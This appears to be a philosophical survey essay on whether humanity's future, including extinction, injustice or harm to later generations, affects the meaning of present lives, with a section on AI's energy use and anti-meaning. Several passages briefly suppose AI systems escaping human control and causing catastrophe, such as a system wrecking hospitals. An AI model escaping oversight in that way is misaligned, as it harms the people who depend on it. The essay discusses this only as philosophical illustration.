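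Knutzen argues that the demands of justice are conditional. If there are going to be people, they ought to build fair institutions. But if humanity died out, there would be no unfair institutions, so the importance of fairness doesn't show that humanity should survive. Knutzen says that feeding everyone may be more important than sending another probe into space. Even so, the wish to find out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to keep the human story going, while the wish to prevent hunger is not.

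Some non-moral projects are *telic*, meaning that they have a goal people could in principle reach. Knutzen's main example is science, whose goal he takes to be a systematic understanding of nature. Nobody knows how close people can get to this goal, because nature may be partly incomprehensible or human minds too limited, but it makes sense to ask how much progress they have made. It makes much less sense to ask this about art. Picasso reportedly said, after visiting the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux, that artists had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Art may have what Knutzen calls *perpetuation-value*, the value of continuing a worthwhile project, but nobody could complete it. Science can also have *progress-value*, the value of completing a worthwhile project or getting closer to completing it.

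The goal has to be worth reaching for its own sake. A mountaineer halfway up a cliff has a reason to go on if the climb would be a real accomplishment or a meaningful experience, but not merely because she has started. Similarly, in Knutzen's view, humanity's having put centuries of work into something is not a reason to put in more.

A referee for the paper asked whose project this is, given that for much of history only privileged people from a few cultures took part in science, sometimes at the expense of other people's worthwhile projects. Knutzen replies that a project can matter without belonging to everyone, and that science is open to all, at least in aspiration. He does not settle what people should do when two worthwhile projects conflict.

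### Meaning without extra welfare

Knutzen argues that scientific progress can matter even when it doesn't make people's lives go better. If later people discovered a single theory of all physical forces and were no better off for knowing it, he thinks their discovery would still be meaningful. He also compares two futures in which the average person is equally well off. Humanity either lasts a long time with little cultural achievement or lasts a shorter time and reaches its full cultural potential. The longer future contains more total welfare, but Knutzen finds it natural to say that the shorter one is more meaningful and that a reasonable person might choose it.

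Knutzen also considers a comparison with people all over the Earth holding up lights in a pattern that would look beautiful from space, though nobody will ever see it and nobody on the ground gets anything out of it. This would be pointless, and progress that benefits nobody may seem to be the same thing on a larger scale. Knutzen admits some sympathy with this worry, but he replies that people pursue science for the sake of something valuable, and can take part in it and care about how it turns out, none of which is true of the lights. The reply shows that a person can coherently value progress apart from welfare. It will not persuade someone who thinks that nothing matters unless it makes somebody's life go better, and Knutzen doesn't claim that it should.

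On his view, the claim that it would be meaningful for humanity to understand nature is about what some future people would do, whoever they turn out to be. It does not treat humanity as a single being with interests of its own. A runner can want her relay team to win without believing that the team is a being that matters over and above its runners.

Progress-value gives humanity only a temporary reason to continue. Once people have completed every worthwhile goal-directed project, extinction would not be bad in this way. The same would be true if humanity had never begun any such project. Knutzen recognises that many readers will find these results very implausible. He answers that extinction can be bad for several reasons, so one may lapse while others remain. Someone who loves humanity, for example, would still have a reason to want it to survive after the last scientific discovery.

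### If collective meaning works like individual meaning

Michal Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, thinks Knutzen has made these reasons too narrow. He asks what would follow if collective meaning existed and arose, as Wolf thinks meaning in a person's life does, through active engagement in projects of worth. He does not argue that collective meaning exists.

One difference is which projects count. Wolf includes ongoing activities as well as tasks with a goal, and her examples of meaningful lives include Einstein's, Cézanne's and Mother Teresa's. By analogy, human history should gain meaning from art and moral effort as well as from science. Art can never be finished, unlike the Sagrada Família, the Barcelona church Masny mentions, which builders began more than 140 years ago. Moral work doesn't end either. Most countries have outlawed slavery, but people still practise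 it in many places, and upholding the laws against it takes continual effort. If these activities give history meaning, people will not run out of meaning-based reasons to continue.

Masny's argument is more convincing for art than for the fight against slavery. A doctor's life may be meaningful because she treats the sick, but nobody would want illness to continue so that doctors could have meaningful lives. Knutzen could say the same about fighting slavery, which would be unnecessary if there were no people to enslave. He has no similar reply about painting and music, because they do not exist to remedy something bad. He would have to say that art gives history perpetuation-value but adds nothing to its meaning, which would be odd, since people readily cite artists' lives as examples of meaningful ones.

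Masny also denies that humanity must already have started a project to have a reason to survive. Wolf describes a character she calls the Blob, who spends her life in "hazy passivity". The Blob has a reason to find a project because she has none. Masny imagines a human species that had never tried to understand the universe, made art or improved the world. By analogy with the Blob, that species would have a reason to begin, and so a reason to survive long enough to do so. On Knutzen's view, it would have no such reason, because it would have nothing to finish.

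The two philosophers also disagree about time. Knutzen had complained that the standard account values a crowded single generation as highly as a trillion generations, provided that total welfare is the same. He called his own view "essentially historical". Masny replies by comparing two futures. In one, humanity completes science in fifty years through the devoted collaboration of billions of people. In the other, this takes five thousand years, with as much engagement and collaboration overall but fewer people working at any one time. Masny thinks the two futures are about equally meaningful. He thinks people should normally prefer a longer future, but only because science takes time and a longer future is likely to contain more science. Someone could add that steady progress is better than one great leap, but a supporter of the welfare-based view could equally say that it is better to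 spread happy lives out over time.

Masny's example shows that the length of the work need not matter in itself, but the past may still matter, since in both futures people complete a science that earlier people began. Knutzen could give up the claim about time and still hold that history matters because it determines which projects are unfinished. To reject that as well, Masny needs the example of the species that never started anything. He also stipulates that people do the work in both futures, which leaves open what would follow if AI systems completed science instead.

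If the analogy holds, meaning-based and welfare-based reasons are quite similar, because in both cases extinction is bad because of the opportunities it would remove. But meaning, unlike welfare, may be something we need only enough of. Wolf thinks that people should want enough meaning in their lives but need not try to get as much as possible. Masny says that collective meaning might be like this too, and that it is an open question when, if ever, human history would have enough. If it already has enough, the reason to continue for the sake of more meaning could be weak, even though there is plenty left to do.

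The analogy between individual and collective meaning is uncertain. Wolf requires a person to care about what she is doing, and humanity has no mind to care with. Knutzen suggests that it might be enough for sufficiently many participants to care, just as a person's life can still mean something to her despite spells of boredom. Masny does not insist that the analogy holds. If it fails and Knutzen is right about when the reasons apply, then collective meaning differs considerably from individual meaning and will need a separate theory.

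### Setiya on justice and the shape of history

In his book *Life Is Hard* (2022), the MIT philosopher Kieran Setiya also argues that the future will settle whether human life has a meaning, but he thinks the answer depends on justice.

Setiya wants to revive the old question about the meaning *of* life. In *Philosophers Should be Keener to Talk About the Meaning of Life*, he wrote that knowing the answer would mean being "reconciled to all that is wrong with the world". In *Life is Hard*, a 2022 interview with Jack Maden, he explained that people who look for the meaning of a work of art want to know what attitude to take towards it and how to feel about it. People who ask about the meaning of life want a true story about human life and its place in the cosmos that gives them the same guidance about life. Religions have such stories, and Setiya thinks there could be a secular one if "the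 arc of human history bends towards justice". A reasonably just society would not make up for the terrible suffering of the past, but people could look back and say that humanity had at least sorted itself out in the end.

On this view, we can't yet know the meaning of human life because it depends partly on what hasn't happened yet. In another interview, Nautilus' *Life Is Hard. And That’s Good* (2022), Setiya said that until people have lived out that history, which he expects to take hundreds or thousands of years, "we just don't know how to feel about human life". When the interviewer suggested telling people who ask about the meaning of life that it is too early to tell, Setiya said that this was exactly right. He also told Thought Economics that the right way to feel about human history depends on how it goes.

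A review in New Humanist compares this with the grand narratives of Hegel and Marx, but points out that Setiya, unlike them, doesn't think any destination is inevitable. The reviewer also notices that Setiya wants people to see the human species as having one big story, yet warns them against seeing their own lives as one that ends in success or failure. In their own lives, he would rather they valued activities that have no end point, such as going for a walk or being a parent.

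Helena de Bres objects to this in the Los Angeles Review of Books. In her reading, much of Setiya's book is about how people harm themselves by concentrating on a single goal, so she is surprised that he then makes the meaning of human life depend on one. She agrees that people should pursue justice, but sees no argument for treating it as the only good that could give humanity's existence meaning. She would rather find meaning over a shorter time and in many smaller things, such as the work of artists, teachers and athletes.

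Setiya has a partial reply. He asks how people could be reconciled to atrocity and injustice, and justice has a special place in his answer because more good paintings would not reconcile anyone to the slave trade. But he does not think justice is enough. He told Nautilus about a conversation between Simone Weil, who cared above all about feeding the hungry, and Simone de Beauvoir, who said that the meaning of life mattered too. Weil answered that Beauvoir had clearly never gone hungry. Setiya gives Weil the last word but thinks Beauvoir had a point, since people fight injustice for the sake of lives worth living, with art, philosophy and science in them. This only partly answers de Bres because, although the goal now includes more than justice, the meaning of history still depends on whether humanity reaches it.

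It is also not quite clear whether humanity has to achieve a just society or only move towards one. Setiya told Maden that human life could have meaning if people "achieve a just society". He spoke to Nautilus of a movement towards justice and flourishing, and New Humanist takes him to mean that people give life meaning by striving for justice together. Suppose that an asteroid destroys humanity after five centuries of steady moral improvement, with much still to do. Human life had no meaning if achievement is necessary, but it may have had a good deal if movement in the right direction is enough. The second view fits Setiya's advice about individual lives better, but it makes meaning depend less on the future, because people can strive for justice now.

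Setiya and Knutzen disagree most directly about whether past injustice gives humanity a reason to continue. Knutzen thinks people should remember past wrongs and make amends for them, but denies that this is a compelling reason to keep the species going. Setiya thinks extinction would end present injustice, but the story of past injustice could then never improve. A person who owes a serious apology may have a reason to want enough time to make it, as well as a reason to make it if she has the time. If humanity's obligations to make amends are similar, Knutzen has dismissed moral reasons for humanity to continue too quickly. But a person can apologise only to someone who is there to receive the apology, and most victims of history's worst crimes are dead. A defender of Setiya therefore has to explain how justice for later people could be a response to wrongs done to earlier ones.

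The three accounts can lead to different verdicts on the same future. The verdicts below are based only on what each philosopher says about meaning, not on other reasons to want humanity to survive.

| What happens to humanity | Knutzen | Masny, if the analogy with Wolf holds | Setiya |
|---|---|---|---|
| It dies out soon | Important work stays unfinished | It loses the chance of more science, art and moral effort | It never achieves a just society |
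| It completes all its goal-directed projects, then dies out | Nothing more is lost | It loses further art and other ongoing activities | The verdict depends on whether it became just |
| It becomes just and flourishing, but makes no more discoveries | It makes no further progress | Art and moral effort can still add meaning | Human life could have a meaning |
| Science advances under a lasting tyranny | Scientific progress still counts | Science adds meaning, but moral effort fails | Human life as a whole lacks the meaning he hopes for |

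### From the whole story to the lives within it

Suppose humanity dies out next century, with science incomplete and injustice widespread. All three accounts imply that human history would then be less meaningful than it might have been. It does not follow that any particular person's life would be less meaningful, because a whole can have a fault that its parts lack. If the builders of the Sagrada Família had abandoned it halfway, the church would have been a failure, but a mason's carving of a leaf might still have been superb.

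Knutzen's discussion supports this separation. He imagines that a million years from now, physical limits rule out any further important cultural development. History has stopped progressing, but people still have friends, make art and think about the quantum world, and their lives may be rich in meaning. Setiya also separates the two questions. ArtsJournal's *Philosophers Don’t Talk* quotes him as writing that the meaning of life "is not an individual possession". De Bres takes him to think that the lives of artists and teachers would be valuable but "ultimately meaningless" if justice never came. That may be right if "ultimately" refers to their place in human history as a whole, but it goes beyond what he told his interviewers if it means that their own lives lacked meaning.

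A philosopher needs a further premise to get from a claim about history to a claim about individual lives. Knutzen's relay race suggests one. The whole team wins a relay, though only one runner crosses the finish line. Knutzen imagines a race so long that the first runners die before it ends, and says that they still share in the victory. The premise would be that part of the meaning of a person's life is her share in what the group achieves. The cancer researcher would then have a share in the eventual cure, and she would lose that share if humanity died out before finding it.

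This premise is plausible within limits. It covers only people who took part in the project, so the end of medical research would be a loss for a medical researcher but not for a potter. The researcher's loss might also be small, since she would still have made her discoveries, used her skill and helped patients in her own time, just as a runner whose team loses may still have run her best race. And with millions of contributors over many centuries, one person's share in the result could be tiny. Knutzen himself warns against giving personal shares too much weight. He thinks it would be "strangely narcissistic" to look at humanity's future achievements and care mainly about one's own contribution to them.

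On a broader premise, a life takes some of its meaning from the history it belongs to, much as a scene in a play can mean something different once the audience knows the ending. This would extend the loss to the potter and everyone else who has ever lived. A shepherd who died four thousand years ago would have had a less meaningful life if humanity destroys itself next century, although he had no part in anything that failed. An enslaved person's life would gain meaning if justice came long after her death. Some people may find that comforting, but Setiya says that a just future would not make up for past suffering, and a philosopher who takes this seriously should hesitate to say that such a future improves the lives of those who suffered.

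The premise about shares in a group's achievement therefore connects the two kinds of meaning better. It makes the dependence claim true for people who work on long shared projects, and the meaning of their lives depends more on the future when more of it lies in the project's result. But if people can share in a success that comes after their deaths, it is hard to see why they could not also share in a later failure they helped to cause.

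## The view that harming later people makes present work worse than meaningless

Some philosophers think that harming people who live later can give a life the opposite of meaning, and they call work that does such harm *anti-meaningful*. Suppose an engineer designs a dam that gives way thirty years after her death and drowns a town. Her work seems worse than meaningless because it did damage, unlike the work of a mason whose church nobody finishes.

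### Meaning below zero

Thaddeus Metz asked his readers to imagine a life spent on things like murdering a husband for his life insurance or destroying the Sphinx for amusement. He asked whether such a life is more like that of a poor person, who lacks something good, or that of an unhappy person, who has something bad. Metz expected them to choose the unhappy person, and he called the bad ingredient "antimatter". Nyholm, in *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life and What Happens After We Die* (2021), pairs this example with one from Iddo Landau. Landau thought it a mistake to rate the meaning of Hitler's life at zero and argued that the scale must continue into negative numbers.

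Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have a similar idea, "bad meaning", but they tie it to what a person does intentionally and the effects she intends. The dam engineer did not intend to drown anyone, so it is doubtful that her work has bad meaning in their sense. Nyholm's idea covers more cases, and most of the difficulties with it come from those extra cases.

In *Anti-Meaning and Why It Matters*, Campbell and Nyholm (2015) argue that anti-meaning explains some ordinary comparisons. Suppose two doctors save equally many patients, but one also sells addictive painkillers. That doctor's life seems less meaningful. If selling the drugs merely had no meaning, the two lives would be equally meaningful, because both doctors did the same amount of good. So selling the drugs seems to take meaning away.

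A sceptic could answer that some scales have no negative half, just as a room cannot be darker than completely dark. The sceptic could also say that the dealer's life is morally worse, or less coherent, without being less meaningful. Nyholm and Campbell (2022), in *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life*, defend the concept of anti-meaning against doubts about its usefulness. The comparison of the doctors gives the concept some support, but only for people who already think that the dealer has lost meaning and not just virtue.

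Campbell and Nyholm sketch four theories of anti-meaning, each matching a leading theory of meaning. If meaning comes from contributing to what is good, anti-meaning comes from contributing to what is bad. If meaning comes from satisfaction, anti-meaning comes from pain and frustration. If meaning comes from achieving one's central goals, anti-meaning comes from failing to achieve them. On a theory like Wolf's, which requires both love and worth, anti-meaning would also need two elements, as in wholehearted devotion to something bad.

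The members of the White Rose, a German resistance group, died opposing the Nazis and did not bring down the regime. The theory about goals implies that this failure put anti-meaning into their lives, but most people would say that their lives were unusually meaningful.

Whether harm to later people can matter at all also depends on the theory of meaning in life. A chemist may love her work and reach all her goals while inventing a product that poisons her great-grandchildren. If satisfaction or achievement is the standard, her life contains no anti-meaning. It does only if meaning depends on how good or bad the things she contributes to actually are, either alone or together with her devotion to them.

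### Disasters that people cause

In Scheffler's asteroid and infertility scenarios, nobody causes the disaster. An asteroid might make a researcher's work pointless, but not harmful. Nyholm therefore asks what would follow if people now alive caused the disaster. He takes the term "ultimate harm" from Persson and Savulescu for harm that makes human life on Earth impossible, and distinguishes it from "irreparable harm", which people survive but with much worse lives. Nuclear war, climate change, resource depletion and AI systems that escape human control could all cause one kind of harm or the other.

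Nyholm assumes that an activity gets its meaning partly from how it fits into a larger picture, that whether it is meaningful or anti-meaningful depends on its actual effects, and that good intentions are not enough to make it meaningful or to keep it from being anti-meaningful. He agrees with followers of Kant that someone with good motives may be a good person however badly things go, but he thinks meaning is different. He concludes that if the way people live now leads to disaster after their deaths, that way of living will have been less meaningful as a result, and perhaps partly anti-meaningful.

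This is a version of the outcome reading, but it confines the damage to people who helped cause the disaster. An AI catastrophe would not put anti-meaning into the life of a potter who had nothing to do with AI. She might lose something for another reason, if Scheffler is right about how much her pottery depends on later people existing.

Nyholm's argument could succeed even if Scheffler's fails. Someone might think that songs and friendships would be just as valuable in an infertile world, and still think that ruining her grandchildren's lives would add something bad to her own. Nyholm adds meaning to Scheffler's four reasons for caring about later generations, but allows that it may only restate one or more of them. That seems too modest, because Scheffler's reasons of interest and reciprocity depend on what later people do for the living, while anti-meaning depends on how the living treat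 them.

Lasting harm fits the argument more easily than extinction does. People in a ruined world suffer, which is uncontroversially bad. But suppose a company's chemical painlessly made everyone infertile. The people who would have been born would not suffer from never existing. Someone who thinks that extra happy lives make the world neither better nor worse would need another reason to call their absence bad, such as the unfinished projects Knutzen discusses or a love of humanity. Nyholm needs to assume only that present actions can have good or bad effects on future generations, and he leaves open how to understand such judgements. If extinction is bad, anti-meaning describes what follows for the lives of those who cause it, but it does not explain why extinction is bad.

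### Petrov and the engineers

Nyholm's main example is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty when a satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile at the Soviet Union, and then five more. His orders were to report the warning to his superiors, which might have led to a large nuclear counterattack. Petrov judged it a false alarm and disobeyed. The Soviet authorities neither punished nor rewarded him. He retired early, suffered a nervous breakdown, and died in 2017 at 77.

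Petrov got little recognition in his lifetime for what he had done, and it may not have made him happy. Nyholm still thinks it was tremendously meaningful, because so many people may have benefited from it, including people born long afterwards.

He then reverses the story so that Petrov obeys, a nuclear war breaks out, and several generations suffer from the damage. Petrov's action would now be anti-meaningful, and so would the work of the engineers who developed the faulty system, even if their intentions were good.

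The engineers resemble AI developers more closely than Petrov does. In both versions of the story they do the same work, make the same mistake and have the same intentions. The decision of an officer they may never have met determines whether their mistake is harmless or catastrophic. If Nyholm is right, the real engineers were very lucky that Petrov was on duty that night, because he kept their work from becoming anti-meaningful.

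The example also depends on what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm. Nyholm says only that a report *might* have started a war, and Petrov's superiors might have recognised that the alarm was false. In that case his disobedience saved nobody, and it was much less meaningful than people suppose if meaning depends on actual effects. Many readers will feel that the decision was meaningful either way, since Petrov had good reason to think that millions of lives were at risk. That reaction fits Kauppinen's account, which is based on realistic prospects, better than an account based on results.

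### What Nyholm claims about AI

Nyholm's argument does not depend on AI becoming superintelligent. A much simpler system could do great damage if it was powerful enough and people lost control of it. It could also lead people to act destructively, as the Soviet warning system's false alarm might have done. He also takes seriously the risk described in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that AI systems could become much more intelligent than people and pursue their goals in ways that threaten humanity's existence.

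AI could also do harm while working exactly as its makers intended. Nyholm cites the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Mark Coeckelbergh, who argue that many AI technologies have a very large carbon footprint. If they are right, later generations would suffer from the energy and resources that AI uses.

Nyholm claims that developing certain AI technologies might be meaningful in the short term, because of the good they could do, and anti-meaningful in the long run, because of the crises they could lead to. He expects the anti-meaning to be partial, and it depends on harm that has not happened yet. He says that people who impose great risks on later generations risk making their own activities less meaningful. So a developer who releases a dangerous system that happens to hurt nobody loses no meaning in this way, though she may have acted very wrongly.

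The contrast between the short term and the long run is ambiguous. Suppose an engineer builds a system that helps the cancer researcher find a treatment, and fifty years later a successor to that system escapes control and wrecks the world's hospitals. One could say that the engineer's work was meaningful for fifty years and then stopped being so, or that it always had a good side and a bad side but people could see only the good one at first. The second interpretation is enough for Nyholm's argument, and easier to believe, because the catastrophe does not undo the recovery of patients treated before it.

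The argument is harder to apply to a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI systems. Nyholm's "irreparable harm" includes lives that are bad in any highly significant way, and lasting powerlessness might qualify. But someone who thinks comfort and companionship are what matter would see no harm in such a future, and so no anti-meaning in the work that led to it.

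### Three arguments for sustainable AI

Nyholm's point about carbon footprints is part of a wider debate about *sustainable AI*. The term covers both AI that can be made and used without serious environmental harm to later people and AI that helps reduce such harm. People usually defend it by appealing to moral duties or to well-being. In 2024 Markus Rüther, who co-wrote *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, asked whether meaning gives us another reason to care about it. He wanted a reason that applies to everyone, even if other reasons can outweigh it, and that philosophers with different theories of meaning could all accept.

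One argument is that people like Nelson Mandela, Mother Teresa and Rosa Parks found meaning in caring for others, and that making AI more sustainable should give a life meaning too because it is also a way of caring for others. Rüther grants that it can, but denies that everyone therefore has a reason to do it. The strength of the reason depends on a person's circumstances and character. A healthcare worker in a pandemic has more urgent things to do, and so does an artist who has just received a once-in-a-lifetime gallery offer. People with no access to AI may have no reason at all. Rüther also doesn't think that every meaningful life must include at least a little concern for sustainable AI. If it had to, the life of a Nobel prize-winner who had never thought about the issue would be as meaningless as that of Sisyphus, which he finds highly counterintuitive.

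The healthcare worker and the artist are weak counterexamples. Rüther is looking for a reason that other reasons can outweigh, and the artist may well have a reason to work on sustainable AI and a better reason to prepare her exhibition. People without access to AI are a stronger counterexample, because it is odd to tell someone that she has a reason to do something she cannot do.

The *afterlife argument* draws on Scheffler. If the meaning of present lives depends partly on how later people fare, and unsustainable AI would leave those people worse off, then the living have a reason to prevent such AI. Rüther thinks the intuitions behind this argument are hard to ignore. He objects that it requires a particular kind of theory of meaning, for example that a meaningful life makes a lasting impact, or fits into a story that continues after death. Philosophers who reject such theories can reject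 the argument. This shows that the argument cannot gain wide agreement, which was Rüther's aim, but not that it is wrong. Someone with good grounds for one of these theories can still use it.

Rüther prefers the *harm argument*. It starts from the premise that harming people is bad, whether they live now or later. People can cause harm by using unsustainable AI or allow it by failing to promote sustainable AI. Harm matters to meaning as well as to morality, as Landau's example of Hitler suggests, so both make a person's life less meaningful. Rüther considers this the best of the three arguments for someone who wants a reason that applies to everyone, because the wish to avoid harm does not depend on a person's talents or situation and most theories of meaning can allow for it. But he thinks the argument still needs a good deal of work, since its defenders have to explain what harm is and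 how to measure it, when an omission counts, how harm affects meaning, and whether anti-meaning exists.

The claim about omissions is hard to reconcile with Rüther's own reasoning. If neglecting sustainable AI reduces the meaning of a life, then the healthcare worker loses some meaning by spending all her time on her patients. Yet Rüther used people like her to show that not everyone has a compelling reason to promote sustainable AI. The argument would be safer if it were limited to people who actively do harm, but then it would only give everyone a reason not to make things worse, rather than a reason to promote sustainable AI.

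Harm to later people is also difficult to measure. If earlier generations had lived differently, different couples would have met and had different children. Many of the people who will live in a warmer world would then never have existed, so it is hard to say that they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. Defenders of the harm argument can reply that it is bad for people to live in misery, whoever they turn out to be, but this is a claim about bad outcomes rather than harm in the usual sense.

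One might also doubt that anti-meaning would motivate anyone. A developer who does not care that her work will hurt millions of people is unlikely to change course when told that it will damage the meaning of her own life. Greaves's objection to Scheffler applies here too, since the victims' suffering is surely a better reason to stop than the developer's loss of meaning. The best reply is that anti-meaning is an additional reason, and that it bears on a choice many people make. Some people go into AI research because they want meaningful work, and they would want to know if that work might be worse than meaningless.

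### How much energy AI uses

Rüther warns against treating all use of unsustainable AI as harmless, and against treating all of it as a threat to human existence. The available figures, mainly from estimates the International Energy Agency (IEA) published in April 2026, support both warnings. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.5 per cent of world demand, according to its *Artificial intelligence*. The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3 per cent. Data centres do much besides run AI, but electricity use in those that focus on AI grew by 50 per cent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030.

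The IEA projects that emissions from data centres will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035. That would be about 2 per cent of emissions from electricity generation, and less than 1.5 per cent of emissions from the whole energy sector. These emissions would not ruin later people's lives by themselves, but they would add to climate change, which might.

AI could also reduce emissions elsewhere. For example, it can adjust a building's heating and cooling to save around 10 per cent of the energy used. The IEA's *AI and climate change*, part of its 2025 report, estimates that existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if people adopted them widely. That is four times what data centres would emit in the agency's main projection, and three times what they would emit in its faster-growth projection. It is about 4 per cent of the 35,000 million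 tonnes that the world emitted by burning fuel in 2024, a figure that PC Gamer takes from the same report. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quoted the report's conclusion that such fears "appear overstated".

These savings may never happen. Energy companies surveyed by the IEA see a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using more AI, and the IEA also mentions scattered data and privacy and security concerns. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes a widening gap between the growth of AI infrastructure and the slower reforms needed to support it. People may also respond to AI in ways that use more energy, such as switching from public transport to self-driving cars.

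Economic growth could also cancel much of the benefit. In its 2026 report, the IEA estimates possible savings of more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption, but also that faster growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in the same year. The two percentages are similar in size, though one can't simply be subtracted from the other because they may not refer to exactly the same total.

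Even if AI saved more energy than it used, that would not show that every developer had done more good than harm. An engineer who designs a heating controller can take credit for the fuel it saves, but a colleague who builds a video generator cannot, unless his work contributed to that saving.

### Whether a tiny share can be anti-meaningful

One person's use of AI accounts for very little of this. According to the IEA, a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. Reasoning, video generation and work by AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can use hundreds or thousands of times more. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) presents IEA charts that show text queries on a scale of tenths of a watt-hour and agents' tasks on a scale of up to 60 watt-hours.

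Suppose someone sends twenty text queries a day and each takes 0.3 watt-hours. In a year she uses about 2.2 kilowatt-hours. The IEA's figures imply that data centres emit very roughly 0.36 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so her queries cause about 0.8 kilograms of emissions. If she instead gives an agent twenty tasks a day at 30 watt-hours each, she causes about 80 kilograms, which is still only about one part in two billion of what data centres emit in a year.

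Nyholm answers the objection that such amounts cannot matter by borrowing Dale Jamieson and Marcello di Paola's distinction between the "episodic" and "systemic" lives of an action. The episodic life is the action's immediate and obvious effects, such as a driver getting quickly to where she wants to go. The systemic life is the action's part in a larger practice, and driving is part of a practice that damages the climate. One long warm shower is harmless, but very many people taking long showers can use up resources. Similarly, a chatbot query may produce a useful travel plan, but together with billions of others it gives companies a reason to build more data centres.

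But Nyholm's assumptions about meaning lead to different conclusions here. If anti-meaning depends on actual effects, the user's share is tiny. It might even be zero, because no one can trace a particular flood or drought to her queries. If anti-meaning depends on how an activity fits into a larger picture, she is part of something that affects the whole planet, however little she adds.

An appeal to the larger picture also risks implying that almost everything people do is anti-meaningful, since almost all of it belongs to some system that harms somebody. Nyholm and his co-authors accept part of this result. They think modern life makes it very hard to avoid activities that harm present or future people. They conclude that such activities work against some of the meaning in ordinary lives, but not that those lives are usually anti-meaningful on the whole.

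One could defend this view without claiming that the user's own emissions hurt anyone, but the defence has little to do with the future. She wants to plan a holiday, and she cannot do so without supporting a system that warms the planet, which nobody wants. She has therefore lost some control over what her actions amount to, and perhaps that loss takes away meaning. This complaint is plausible, but she would have lost the same control even if engineers later removed all the extra carbon from the air and nobody ever suffered from it.

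Wolf's version of Sisyphus raises a further problem, especially since Nyholm says he broadly accepts her theory of meaning. Wolf doubts that Sisyphus's life gains any meaning when his stone happens to scare off the vultures. If she is right, it is unclear why an accidental harm that a person neither knows nor cares about should add anti-meaning. Many users now know that AI uses a lot of energy, but this does little to solve the problem, because Wolf's theory requires a person to be actively engaged with the thing that has value, and the user is engaged with her holiday.

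Unlike the user, the engineer who builds the system may have devoted years to it and loved the work. If the system turns out to be disastrous, she was devoted to something bad, which is what anti-meaning would be on a theory like Wolf's. She can also have a much larger effect than a user. The largest AI data centres can each draw more than 100 megawatts, which the IEA compares to the electricity use of 100,000 households. A design decision that raised one such centre's consumption by a tenth would add as much as 10,000 households use. Nyholm similarly says that most people cannot do nearly as much good or harm to later generations as a famous campaigner like Greta Thunberg or a political leader who persuades millions that climate change is not real.

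If people lose control of an AI system, even a small share of the harm could be terrible. If ten thousand people contributed equally to a system that killed a billion, each one's share would be a hundred thousand deaths. But if one of them had resigned, the company would probably have hired someone else and the same people would have died, so judged by the difference she made, her work did almost no harm.

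The cancer researcher's credit is open to the same doubt as the engineer's blame, since somebody else would probably have made her discoveries a few years later if she had never gone into medicine. People who think she still shares in the cure, as an early runner shares in her team's victory, cannot excuse the engineer merely because someone else would have done the engineer's job. They could reply that the runner was trying to win and the engineer was not trying to kill anyone, but this relies on the engineer's intentions, and Nyholm denies that good intentions are enough.

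## The view that present lives keep their meaning whatever comes later

On each of the views described so far, the meaning of the cancer researcher's life, or of the history she belongs to, depends partly on what happens after she dies. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that she could learn that humanity will soon end and still have every prospect of a meaningful life. They can accept that extinction would be terrible while denying that it would do much damage to the lives of people who are already here. Stefan Riedener raises a different objection, that helping people a million years from now adds much less meaning to a life than helping people close at hand.

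### Nagel on the next million years

Nagel (1971), in *The Absurd*, rejects the argument that life is absurd because nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He argues that if what we do now will be unimportant then, by the same reasoning what happens then is unimportant now, including the fact that our actions will no longer matter. He adds that lasting importance would not help, because if our concerns are absurd today, it is hard to see how their mattering in a million years could make them less so.

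Nagel's first argument is weaker than it looks, because a later fact can matter now even if present facts will not matter later. What a woman of thirty eats for lunch today will not matter when she is seventy, but it matters now whether she will be destitute at seventy. The argument does work against someone who thinks that distance in time alone makes things unimportant, because we are just as distant from the people who will have forgotten us. His second argument does not depend on the first.

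Together they are a good answer to Alvy Singer, and to anyone who, like Morgenthau, thinks that a life needs a lasting memorial. Their view is one version of the justification reading, but the cancer researcher's is different. She wanted her work to cure people, not to matter in a million years, and the news means that it probably won't cure them.

### What people value for its own sake

Scheffler's critics therefore have to explain what would be left for people who face an end much closer than Alvy's. Harry Frankfurt, in his comment in *Death and the Afterlife*, points to things that people value for their own sake. Oxford University Press's *How the Afterlife Matters*, a page of study questions on his comment, mentions music, friendship and creative activity. If a string quartet is worth playing for its own sake, the musicians have the same reason to play it whether or not anyone will be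 alive in fifty years. Frankfurt also thinks that an artist could find it enormously satisfying to paint a marvellous picture that nobody will be alive to admire after doomsday.

This is an objection to the justification reading. Frankfurt also doubts the attitude reading, because he expects people to respond to the end of humanity in different ways. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he adds that people may want the species to continue simply because natural selection has given them that desire. If so, the strength of the desire is poor evidence that their activities need a future. But an attitude produced by natural selection can still be well founded, as the dislike of pain is.

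Altshuler defends Scheffler by separating the value of a thing from the value of producing more of it. Someone may believe that philosophy is worth doing for its own sake and still see no point in writing another article. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, certain that the sea will cover the island soon after he dies, and doubts that Frankfurt would spend his time writing a reply to Scheffler. Creative work is hard, and much of the motivation for it comes from working for an audience. Altshuler even thinks an achievement is in an important sense incomplete without one.

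But there is nobody else on the island, so the story shows at most that Frankfurt needs readers. In the infertile world he would have them for decades. Altshuler anticipates this objection and suggests that approval has to be ongoing, since otherwise an author cannot tell good work from work that suits a fad. This reply is weak, because most fads pass in much less than forty years, and later readers' approval seems to be evidence that a book was good rather than part of what made it good.

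### A last generation that carries on

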